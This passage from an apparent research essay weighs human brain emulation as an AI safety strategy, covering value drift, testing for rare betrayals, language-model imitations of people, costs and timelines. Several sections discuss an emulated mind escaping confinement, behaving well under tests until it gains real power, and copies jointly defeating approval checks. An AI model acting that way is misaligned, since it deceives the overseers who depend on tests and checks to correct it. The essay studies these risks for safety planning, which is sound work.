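A faithful emulation would wake up with the person's friendships, projects and fears for the world, and would have no obvious reason to give them up just because it now ran on a computer. Some people have endured years of isolation without becoming cruel, and some have willingly given up great power.

But no human has lived in the conditions an emulation might face. At 1,000 times human speed, an hour's conversation with someone outside would last six weeks for the emulation. Even at ten times human speed, the four years in the drift example would pass in five months of calendar time. The emulation might also know that it was one of a thousand copies, or that its operators could erase its last week.

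Brunet conjectures that an agent behaves differently if it knows that others can reset it. People are careful partly because they have to live with their mistakes and broken promises, and an emulation that expects operators to undo its failures may become less careful. Brunet proposes testing this with artificial agents. Some would believe that operators could reset them and others would not, and operators would secretly undo the consequences for half of the agents in each group. If the conjecture is right, the agents' caution should depend on what they believe rather than on what the operators do.

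How operators treat an emulation could also affect its loyalty. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that it would be very hard to avoid both creating dangerous AI and mistreating AI that deserves moral consideration. Emulations are a clear example of the conflict. Confinement, constant surveillance and frequent resets would make an emulation safer to run, but a decent person subjected to them might well try to escape, and so might a perfect copy of that person.

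Operators could limit drift by using what Brunet calls delegates. They would start each copy of the emulation from the same tested state, give it one task, and end it once it had written a report. A delegate that runs for an afternoon has little time to change. But if a delegate cares about its future, ending it might be wrong, and expecting to be ended might change how it behaves.

Perfect fidelity guarantees only that an emulation will respond to speed, isolation and power as the person would have, and the person might not know how they would have responded.

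### Making an emulation smarter

People gain knowledge and skills for decades and mostly keep their affections, which gives some reason to hope that enhancing an emulation could preserve its values. Engineers could also make the changes in small steps, test the emulation after each one, and ask unmodified copies to look for signs of trouble.

Small errors could still add up, so a great deal depends on how well tests catch them. If each step has a 1% chance of damaging the emulation's values, the chance of getting through 100 steps undamaged is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If tests catch and reverse nine in ten harmful changes, that chance rises to about 90%.

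Testing an enhanced emulation is harder than testing a copy because there is no enhanced original to compare it with. Enhancement is meant to change how the emulation thinks, so a judge would find differences from the person even if it had gone perfectly, and would have to distinguish better understanding from altered aims. For example, an enhanced emulation might break a promise and explain that the original person would have agreed after enough thought. If the explanation were too complicated for unmodified copies of that person to follow, they couldn't tell whether it was true.

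Engineers don't know which features of a brain hold a person's values, so they can't leave those features alone when enhancing an emulation. Drugs can already alter personality, and making someone far more intelligent would be a much larger intervention. Competition could encourage such changes, because a developer who gave an emulation a working memory of a million items, instead of the human handful, might outperform one who kept it recognisably human.

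### Counting rare failures

Even an unmodified emulation would need to be extremely reliable if it made many important decisions. Suppose that it fails with probability p on each decision, where failing means doing something its operators would regard as a betrayal. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

If an emulation has probability p of failing in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials falls to 5% when np is about 3. Testers who see no failures in n trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 at that confidence takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 trials in total if one failure occurs.

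Even a low failure rate might be too high for an emulation to be trusted. An emulation that fails once in 10,000 decisions will fail about 100 times in a million. To be 95% confident that an emulation fails less than once in a million decisions on average, testers would need three million trials without a failure. At five minutes per trial, one emulation would need more than 28 years to complete them.

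Emulations have an advantage over people here, because operators could run the trials on many copies at once and reset each copy afterwards. This would be expensive and might be cruel, since it would put someone through thousands of betrayals, threats and temptations.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the decisions the emulation will face in use. Suppose an emulation behaves perfectly except in one kind of situation, which comes up once in 100,000 decisions and always leads to betrayal. Thirty thousand randomly chosen trials have a 74% chance of missing that situation, but it would come up about ten times in a million real decisions. Testers could search for such situations, but the emulation might recognise a test. The person scanned would have known beforehand that tests were coming, and someone waiting for real power would have a strong reason to behave well until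 they had it.

Even a perfect copy would have rare failures, because it would inherit them from the person copied. Brains are noisy, and a very good person might do something terrible under pressure one time in 10,000. Societies already depend on imperfect people and limit the damage by requiring second signatures, hearing appeals and making decisions reversible.

These safeguards work less well when the people checking one another are copies of the same person. Suppose a dangerous action needs approval from three people, each of whom wrongly approves one such action in 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, all three approve a dangerous action only once in a billion cases. If the three are instead copies of one person, and half of that person's mistakes come from a weakness all the copies share, such as an argument they always find convincing, all three approve a dangerous action about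 once in 2,000 cases. Different random noise in each copy doesn't help with a shared weakness.

Emulating three different people would reduce the problem but might not remove it. If engineers used the same faulty learning rule for all three, they could all drift in the same direction.

### Cheaper copies made from interviews

Language-model imitations of particular people don't require a brain scan. If these imitations captured people's values well enough, there would be much less reason to build emulations for that purpose.

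For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. An early version of this work produced the 85% figure that *Twin-2K-500* cites. In a revised version, Park and colleagues gave the interviews and survey answers to Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 5.5 and asked it to predict each person's answers to other questions in a long-running social survey.

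The imitations gave the same answer as the person 72.8% of the time. People repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time two weeks later, so the imitations matched people about 92% as often as people matched themselves. But always choosing the most common answer would have matched 59.3% of the time, so the imitations closed about two-thirds of the gap between that method and people's own consistency.

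The imitations did worse when real money was at stake. Participants played five economic games that measured generosity, trust and cooperation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the imitations' choices were off by 0.29 on average, slightly more than if Park and colleagues had predicted the average choice for everyone. Participants' own choices differed by 0.21 between sessions. People's descriptions of themselves may not reveal how they act when kindness requires a sacrifice. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) found a similar pattern in healthcare decisions. Language models matched people at some stages of moral reasoning but differed systematically from them on decisions with serious consequences.

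Imitations can also look better than they are because most people give similar answers to many questions. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built imitations of people from their answers to more than 500 questions and compared them with the same people in 19 new studies. The imitations scored 74.8% on a measure of how close their answers were to the people's own. Imitations based on 14 demographic facts, such as age and political party, scored 74.6%, and a model given no information about the person scored 73.4%. The correlation between people's answers and their imitations' answers, which measures how well the imitations predict who will answer higher than whom, averaged only 0.20.

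Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, separated what is particular to one person from what is typical of people in general by subtracting the average answer to each question. When people answered the same questions about four weeks apart, 61% of the variation in what remained was stable. Most of the stable part was specific to particular questions, such as being unusually strict about tax evasion but relaxed about gambling. A language model recovered about a tenth of it, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%. Training two models further on human answers made them worse at this.

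In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) got better results with data from a long-running German household survey. Their best imitations scored 78.8% for closeness, compared with about 65% for models with no personal information, and the highest correlation was 0.59. The survey covers topics such as work, family and household equipment, so some answers probably predict others well.

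| Study | Measure | No information about the individual | Imitation | The person's own earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Survey answers matched | 59.3% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Park and colleagues | Average error in economic games (lower is better) | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Peng and colleagues | Closeness of answers in new studies | 73.4% | 74.8% | Not measured |
| Kinzinger and Hartmann | Closeness of answers in a household survey | About 65% | 78.8% | Not reported |
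| Ahn and colleagues | Stable, question-specific differences recovered | 0% | About 10% | 58% |

Peng, Ahn and their colleagues scored only models older than the one Park and colleagues used, so part of the gap between the studies may already have closed. But this kind of failure matters for alignment, because anyone who chose a person to copy for their exceptional integrity would want to keep what sets that person apart from the average.

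In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models people's Facebook posts and asked the models to fill in a personality questionnaire as each person would. The models were least accurate for people with extreme traits, often placing them too close to the centre. The models were old by 2026 standards, and Facebook posts contain less useful information than a two-hour interview, so a newer model with better data might do much better.

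### Situations nobody has tested

An emulation's main advantage over an imitation, such as the model trained on a diary, should appear in situations the data doesn't cover. If someone has never faced blackmail, a language model can only extrapolate their response from other data. An accurate emulation would feel the person's fear and shame, or at least reproduce their effects, and respond accordingly. It would also keep learning as the person would have, whereas an imitation's views would change in whatever way its language model's training and design produce.

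That advantage depends on the constants being accurate, and the crab circuits showed that ordinary tests can't fully check this. An emulation with slightly wrong constants might even predict the person's response less well than a good imitation, because the imitation's errors tend towards average human behaviour, while the emulation's could be in any direction.

The two kinds of copy also differ in how long developers can check them. The person can correct an imitation for years, and developers can compare its predictions with what the person does. An emulation has no living original, so developers can compare it only with records made before the scan. Volunteers could repeat the same moral and practical tests over several years before the scan to show how much they normally vary and change. Those records would help operators notice early drift, but after a few decades they would describe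 a much younger person than the emulation.

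## Whether emulations could arrive in time to matter

A faithful emulation of a trustworthy person could make the arrival of superhuman AI safer only if it existed early enough to influence that arrival. The emulation-first strategy is to develop human emulations before, or instead of, building superhuman AI by other means. As of late 2026, emulation is far behind AI. Nobody has faithfully emulated a worm, while Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI is overtaking people in one domain after another.

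### Bostrom's doubts about emulation first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, examined the strategy in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 27*, Katja Grace's reading guide to the relevant chapter, summarises three advantages that emulations might have over other AI and Bostrom's doubts about each.

| Possible advantage | Doubt |
|---|---|
| People already understand how human minds perform | Nobody knows how modified emulations would behave, and developers can design other AI to be easy to understand |
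| Emulations would inherit human values | This may take higher fidelity than an emulation needs to do useful work, and people are often not very nice |
| The rise to superintelligence might be slower, leaving more time to react | It might not be slower, and a slow rise makes it more likely that several rival powers end up with superintelligence |

Getting emulations first would also not remove the need to make other AI safe, because someone would probably build it later. Suppose building AI directly carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. If emulations carry a 10% risk and the later arrival of other AI carries 12%, the chance of avoiding catastrophe in both transitions is 0.9 × 0.88, or 79%, slightly below the 80% for building AI directly. The later risk might be lower than 12%, because fast, numerous and perhaps enhanced emulations would be better able than people to control a new AI. Bostrom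 thought emulations would probably reduce the risk of the first transition, but that the total effect was unclear.

Bostrom also worried about partial success. In an article for The Conversation, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), he predicted that a crude emulation technology, producing a "distorted human-ish mind", would come before an accurate one. Even earlier, the research would probably lead to neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's working principles without copying any particular brain. Programmers could reproduce how the brain learns without knowing what makes people care about one another. He considered this one of the worse routes to advanced AI because developers could succeed without fully understanding what they had built.

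He therefore thought the case for promoting emulation was stronger for people who were pessimistic about controlling other AI and less worried about neuromorphic AI. It was also stronger if the two technologies were likely to arrive at about the same time, because extra effort could then change which came first. AI researchers disagreed about whether emulation was a serious contender. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* describes a survey that asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. None of the 100 most cited authors in AI chose brain emulation, but 46% of participants did at conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

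### Mapping the brain's motives

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, made a more limited case in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023). In his theory, the cortex and a few other regions run large learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem do other jobs, including producing the innate drives behind hunger and human social instincts. Byrnes wants researchers to understand these drives long before they understand the learning algorithms. If they understood the algorithms first, people could build an AI that learned like a brain without knowing how to make it compassionate.

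A connectome should help mostly with the drives. A map of the cortex mainly shows what one brain has learned, and only indirectly how it learns. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits, and a map would let researchers trace each one, though they would still have to work out what it does.

Byrnes expected that anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could also build brain-like AI, and that somebody would build such AI before anyone achieved emulation. But if complete human connectomes had already been recorded by then, emulation might come "close to a tie". With luck and very good secrecy, emulations might even exist for a few years before brain-like AI did. He hoped for human connectomes in the 2030s.

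He also listed reasons emulation might still take years longer. Unlike developers of brain-like AI, developers of an emulation could not replace a part of the brain they didn't understand with one of their own design. The brain's algorithms might also run best on chips in a form quite unlike neurons, and translating a person's memories into that form might damage them.

Byrnes expected language models and their successors to level off before they could radically transform the world, but that looks much less likely in late 2026. If AI descended from language models becomes superhuman first, emulation and brain-like AI may still arrive at nearly the same time, but too late to matter.

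Supporters still have a good argument for mapping the brain's drives. Marblestone and Payne point out in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that existing maps of mammalian brains cover pieces of cortex and omit the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. Mapping those structures could help researchers design an AI's reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour during training. Developers currently rely heavily on people's ratings of a model's answers, which shape its outward behaviour but perhaps not its underlying drives.

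Mapping has also become cheaper much faster than experts expected. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost $7 billion to $21 billion, nearly all of it for human proofreading. Schons now thinks one could be mapped in about five years for $100 million. The improvement comes from expansion microscopy, protein tags that give each neuron its own colour, and a Google program that cuts proofreading about eightyfold.

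### The argument that emulation research does harm

One critic accepts that a true human emulation would probably be worth its risks, given the dangers of other AI, but argues that research towards it is harmful by default. Before researchers complete an emulation, they will spend years with partial results, such as an accurate model of how a single neuron changes as it learns. These results could make AI more capable long before they were enough to reproduce a humane person, and AI companies are well equipped to exploit them. AI would then advance faster, leaving less time to make it safe. The critic thinks that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would do harm, and that most projects would end in that range.

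Shortcuts would make this worse. If modellers lack data on a brain mechanism, they can use machine learning to train a substitute until the model performs well. But an algorithm that works is much easier to find than the one human brains use. The result might resemble a person for thirty seconds and then gradually become alien. A frozen emulation would avoid revealing the brain's learning rules, but the critic expects it to be about as useful as a language model, and language models already exist.

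A secret project could in principle keep partial results away from AI companies, though the critic doubts that anyone could keep such a large project secret for long enough. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tentatively favoured openness instead. They argued that it would make emulation safer if the computers running it could be kept secure, but might make it more dangerous otherwise. But they were considering the risks of emulations themselves, and openness would not stop AI companies from using the research.

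Whether a push for emulation reduces risk depends on how often it would end in brain-inspired AI instead. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 20% with ordinary AI, 10% if emulations come first, and 30% if someone hastily builds AI from brain research. If the push leads to brain-inspired AI with probability q and to emulations otherwise, the risk in percent is

30q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 20q.

This is below 20% only if q is less than a half.

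Past experience suggests that funding emulation research would speed up AI only slightly. The 2026 LessWrong memo on emulation and the AI transition lists 20 major innovations in deep learning and finds that neuroscience strongly influenced only two of them. It estimates that neuroscience contributes about 3% of progress in AI, and that an extra $100 million for emulation would be about 7% of a year's relevant neuroscience spending. Multiplying the two gives 0.2% of a year's AI progress, so the money would bring advanced AI forward by about a day.

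The critic replies that little has spilled over because nobody has got far in emulating a brain. That is a fair objection to using past averages, since a project close to success would have much more knowledge to spill over. But others are already looking for the same knowledge. The critic mentions Flourish, a company with $500 million that, according to one of its neuroscientists, wants to discover the brain's "core algorithm". If such a company succeeds first, emulation research will add less danger.

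### Forecasts for a human emulation

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, simulated 100,000 possible futures in which emulation could arrive only once computers, scanning and neuroscience were all good enough. If it arrived at all, it had a 50% chance of arriving before 2064 and a 2.4% chance of arriving before 2040. With a different set of historical data on computing power, the chance before 2040 rose to 10%.

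Sandberg's model sampled the necessary level of detail at random, usually close to level 5 on the roadmap's scale, which includes ion channels. If an emulation had to include proteins (level 7), computers would probably never be powerful enough. He warned that the results mostly reflected his own guesses. Computing power was the last requirement met in 56% of the simulated futures, and neuroscience in 35%. He pointed out that if neuroscience came last, the breakthrough could come suddenly, after a long period of no apparent progress.

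Schons gives more recent estimates, which he calls optimistic.

| Target | Cost | Date | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval zebrafish | About $100 million | Within three to eight years | Software largely replaces human proofreaders, and recordings cover far more of the brain |
| Mouse | About $1 billion | 2030s | Emulation of a smaller brain has succeeded |
| Human | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s | Modellers can infer neurons' activity from dead tissue |

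He says that costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50. He estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion at current prices, so his figure for a complete emulation assumes that prices will keep falling. That figure also covers only a generic brain, and a copy of a particular trusted person would come later.

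### Sixteen thousand microscope-years

The LessWrong memo estimates what it would take to scan and run one human brain. Its author developed the ideas and edited the main text with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, but says the model wrote most of the appendices, which contain much of the detailed arithmetic.

The scanning estimate starts from LICONN, the form of expansion microscopy that can resolve synapses. One microscope imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres of brain in 6.5 hours, so it could image about 1.3 cubic millimetres in a year. A human brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, which would take one microscope about 900,000 years. Another kind of microscope collects image data 56 times faster, so about 16,000 of them could scan a whole brain in one year. At $175,000 to $250,000 each, they would cost roughly $3 billion to $4 billion. But the faster microscopes can't yet resolve enough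 detail, so the estimate assumes that engineers can combine their speed with LICONN's resolution.

It also assumes one round of staining, which can label four to six kinds of protein. At five proteins a round, an emulation that needed 20 proteins labeled would take four rounds and 64,000 microscope-years. If it needed 300, which is more than anyone can currently stain in one piece of tissue, the total would be nearly a million microscope-years.

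The AI-written appendix on scanning contains at least two mistakes. It assumes that imaging a cubic millimetre takes 6.5 hours, but LICONN imaged only a thousandth of that volume in that time. At the assumed speed, the whole brain would take only about 900 microscope-years. It also gives the expanded width of a one-millimetre block as 16 centimetres, but sixteenfold expansion would make it 16 millimetres, so its estimate of the gel's volume is a thousand times too large. Neither mistake affects the figure of 16,000 microscope-years, but both are reasons to treat the appendices with caution.

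### Forty thousand dollars an hour

The memo estimates that one emulation running at human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, widely used AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Its central estimate is 20,000 chips, which would cost $40,000 an hour at $2 per chip per hour.

These figures depend more on memory than on processing speed. If the program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, about 5,000 chips could do the calculations. But the chips must also store the current state of all 170 trillion synapses, including inactive ones, so the hardware needed depends on how much information must be stored for each synapse.

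| Information stored | Total memory | H100s | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen emulation, reduced precision (10 bytes per synapse) | 1.7 petabytes | 21,000 | $43,000 |
| With learning, reduced precision (about 20 bytes) | 3.5 petabytes | 44,000 | $88,000 |
| With learning, full precision (32 bytes) | 5.4 petabytes | 68,000 | $136,000 |
| 1,000 molecular quantities per synapse (4,000 bytes) | 680 petabytes | 8.5 million | $17 million |

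The last row is a hypothetical case, and the others use the memo's estimates of memory per synapse. The memo's central figure of 20,000 chips also depends on being able to delete many of the weakest synapses, which would reduce the memory needed from 3.5 petabytes to about 2. Nobody has tested whether a detailed brain simulation would still behave correctly without them. If the deleted synapses were mainly excitatory, for instance, the network's activity might fall too low.

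Speed is also limited, because all the chips have to finish each step of 0.1 milliseconds of brain time before any can start the next. At ten times human speed, each step would have to finish in 10 microseconds, but the calculations alone take about 11. The memo therefore puts the maximum at about five times human speed. At that speed, an hour of the emulated person's work would cost $8,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. The same 20,000 chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

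That makes emulations a poor source of ordinary labour, but a government or a large company could still run a few for very important decisions. Running one continuously for a year would cost about $350 million. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That is enough to run about 230 emulations for a year, but time is a more serious obstacle than money.

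### At least a year, even with advanced AI

AGI could do much of the work that now slows emulation research, such as proofreading connectomes, designing experiments and writing software. But some steps involve living cells or chemistry and have to happen in order. Researchers would first need to learn how neurons change over time by studying cultured neurons, which can take months to mature. They would then test the whole method on mice, which would take at least several months even if each attempt took only two months. They would scan a person only after that, and preparing the tissue takes several weeks.

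The LessWrong memo estimates a total time of about six months if nearly everything works the first time and someone spends about $10 billion, but it considers more than a year more likely. Schons also doubts that AI will make the whole process dramatically faster, because dozens of steps depend on one another and chemistry and physics limit many of them. If half of a twenty-year project were laboratory work, the project would still take ten years even if AI finished the other half instantly.

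The schedule also depends on the fidelity required. A cautious project might test its method on monkeys before scanning a person. It would also need to check whether the emulation's values drifted. In the earlier example, a faulty learning rule took four years to change a person as much as ordinary life does. An emulation running at five times human speed would take almost ten months to reach that point, nearly doubling a one-year schedule.

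The memo's author expects AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten. If that forecast and Schons's dates are both right, AGI will arrive well before a human emulation. The emulation would then matter only if people held back from building much more powerful AI while they waited for it.

### The slowdowns of 2026

AI companies slowed down several times in 2026, but only briefly. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a security breach had forced the company to pause model training. Anthropic temporarily changed its pace around the beginning of September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step, but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

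On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Ortutay reported that no particular incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is a long time in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

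The six-week delay is about an eighth of the memo's one-year minimum for emulation, and that year starts only once AGI exists. The delay also applied to only one company. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called Amodei's essay announcing the delay a step in the right direction that did not go far enough.

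### A pause that may collapse

The memo considers a more favourable case, in which governments agree to stop developing more powerful AI but the agreement may break down. If the risk of collapse stays constant, at a rate of h per month, the chance that the pause lasts at least t months is e^(−ht).

Suppose that emulations would take T months to build if someone funds preparatory work now, and T + Δ months otherwise. The preparation makes a difference only if the pause survives for T months and then collapses within the next Δ. The probability of this is

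e^(−hT) − e^(−h(T+Δ)) = e^(−hT)(1 − e^(−hΔ)) ≤ hΔe^(−hT).

The expression on the right is largest when h = 1/T, which means that the pause lasts as long as the build time on average. The gain can therefore never be more than

Δ/(eT),

where e is about 2.718. The memo estimates that an extra $100 million spent before AGI would save only about 0.3 months, because AGI would soon redo most of the earlier work. With a build time of 12 months, the greatest possible gain is 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%.

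| Average length of pause | Chance it lasts 12 months | Gain from saving 0.3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1 year | 37% | 0.9% |
| 5 years | 82% | 0.4% |
| 20 years | 95% | 0.1% |

Either way, a very fragile pause will probably collapse before the emulations are ready, and a very stable one will probably last until they are.

The memo uses a gain of 0.3% as a realistic average. It guesses that there is a 1% chance of a world in which emulations are useful and governments agree on a pause, and that having emulations in time would reduce the risk of catastrophe in that world by ten percentage points. Multiplied together, these figures imply that $100 million reduces the overall risk by about 1 in 330,000. If the events of 2026 have raised the 1% chance to 10%, the reduction is about 1 in 33,000.

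The limit of Δ/(eT) also assumes a constant risk of collapse, but real agreements may have expiry dates or face elections. If a pause were certain to end after exactly 12 months, saving 0.3 months could allow a project that would otherwise finish a week late to finish in time. But nobody making the investment years in advance could know that the timing would be so close.

The most important number is Δ, the time that early work would save. If early work could shorten the project from 18 months to 12, the greatest possible gain would be about 15%. The memo's estimate of the time saved by everything the field does before AGI is only half a month to three months. That estimate should be higher if AGI could not quickly replace years of animal experiments.

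### A long pause, faster neuroscience or a smaller goal

A long enforced pause would most improve the prospects of emulation. Lifland argues that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, and wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic rules may be good. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", although he wants to slow it down.

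Timing the pause would be difficult. The one-year estimate assumes that AGI already exists and can help with the research. If the pause began before AGI, emulation would follow a schedule closer to Schons's. If a human emulation took 25 years, a pause with a constant risk of collapse would have to last 36 years on average to have an even chance of surviving that long. A pause that began after AGI could be much shorter, but governments would have to stop people from using AGI to build something more powerful. An agreement that restricted large computing clusters would also need an exemption for emulations, since an emulation that used 20,000 advanced chips could look much like a forbidden AI project.

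Without a pause in AI development, faster neuroscience would help only if it sped up emulation more than it sped up AI research. AI has already made proofreading far cheaper, and it may learn to infer what a neuron does from its structure and molecules. But an AI that could work out how the brain learns could probably also help design better AI, and that work doesn't require microscopy or animal experiments. Neuroscience would be more likely to catch up if AI progress stalled for technical reasons.

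Emulation research could also be useful without producing a person. Foresight Institute's 2024 workshop included a group of talks on "lo-fi approaches" to emulation. A reviewer of *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* suggested that an AI might study an emulation to infer human values. But that would still require an emulation. The LessWrong memo points out that researchers can already interview and test living people, and that language models have learned a great deal about human values from human writing.

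Mapping the brain's drives is the most practical of these goals. The human hypothalamus is no larger than about four cubic centimetres. If imaging a whole brain takes 16,000 microscope-years, imaging the hypothalamus once at the same rate would take at most about 50. Researchers could compare several people and study the same circuits in living animals, without copying anyone's memories. The map would be most useful to developers who wanted to give an AI brain-like innate drives. Today's language models acquire most of their behaviour from human writing and later training, so even a complete account of how the hypothalamus produces affection might not tell developers how to change those models.
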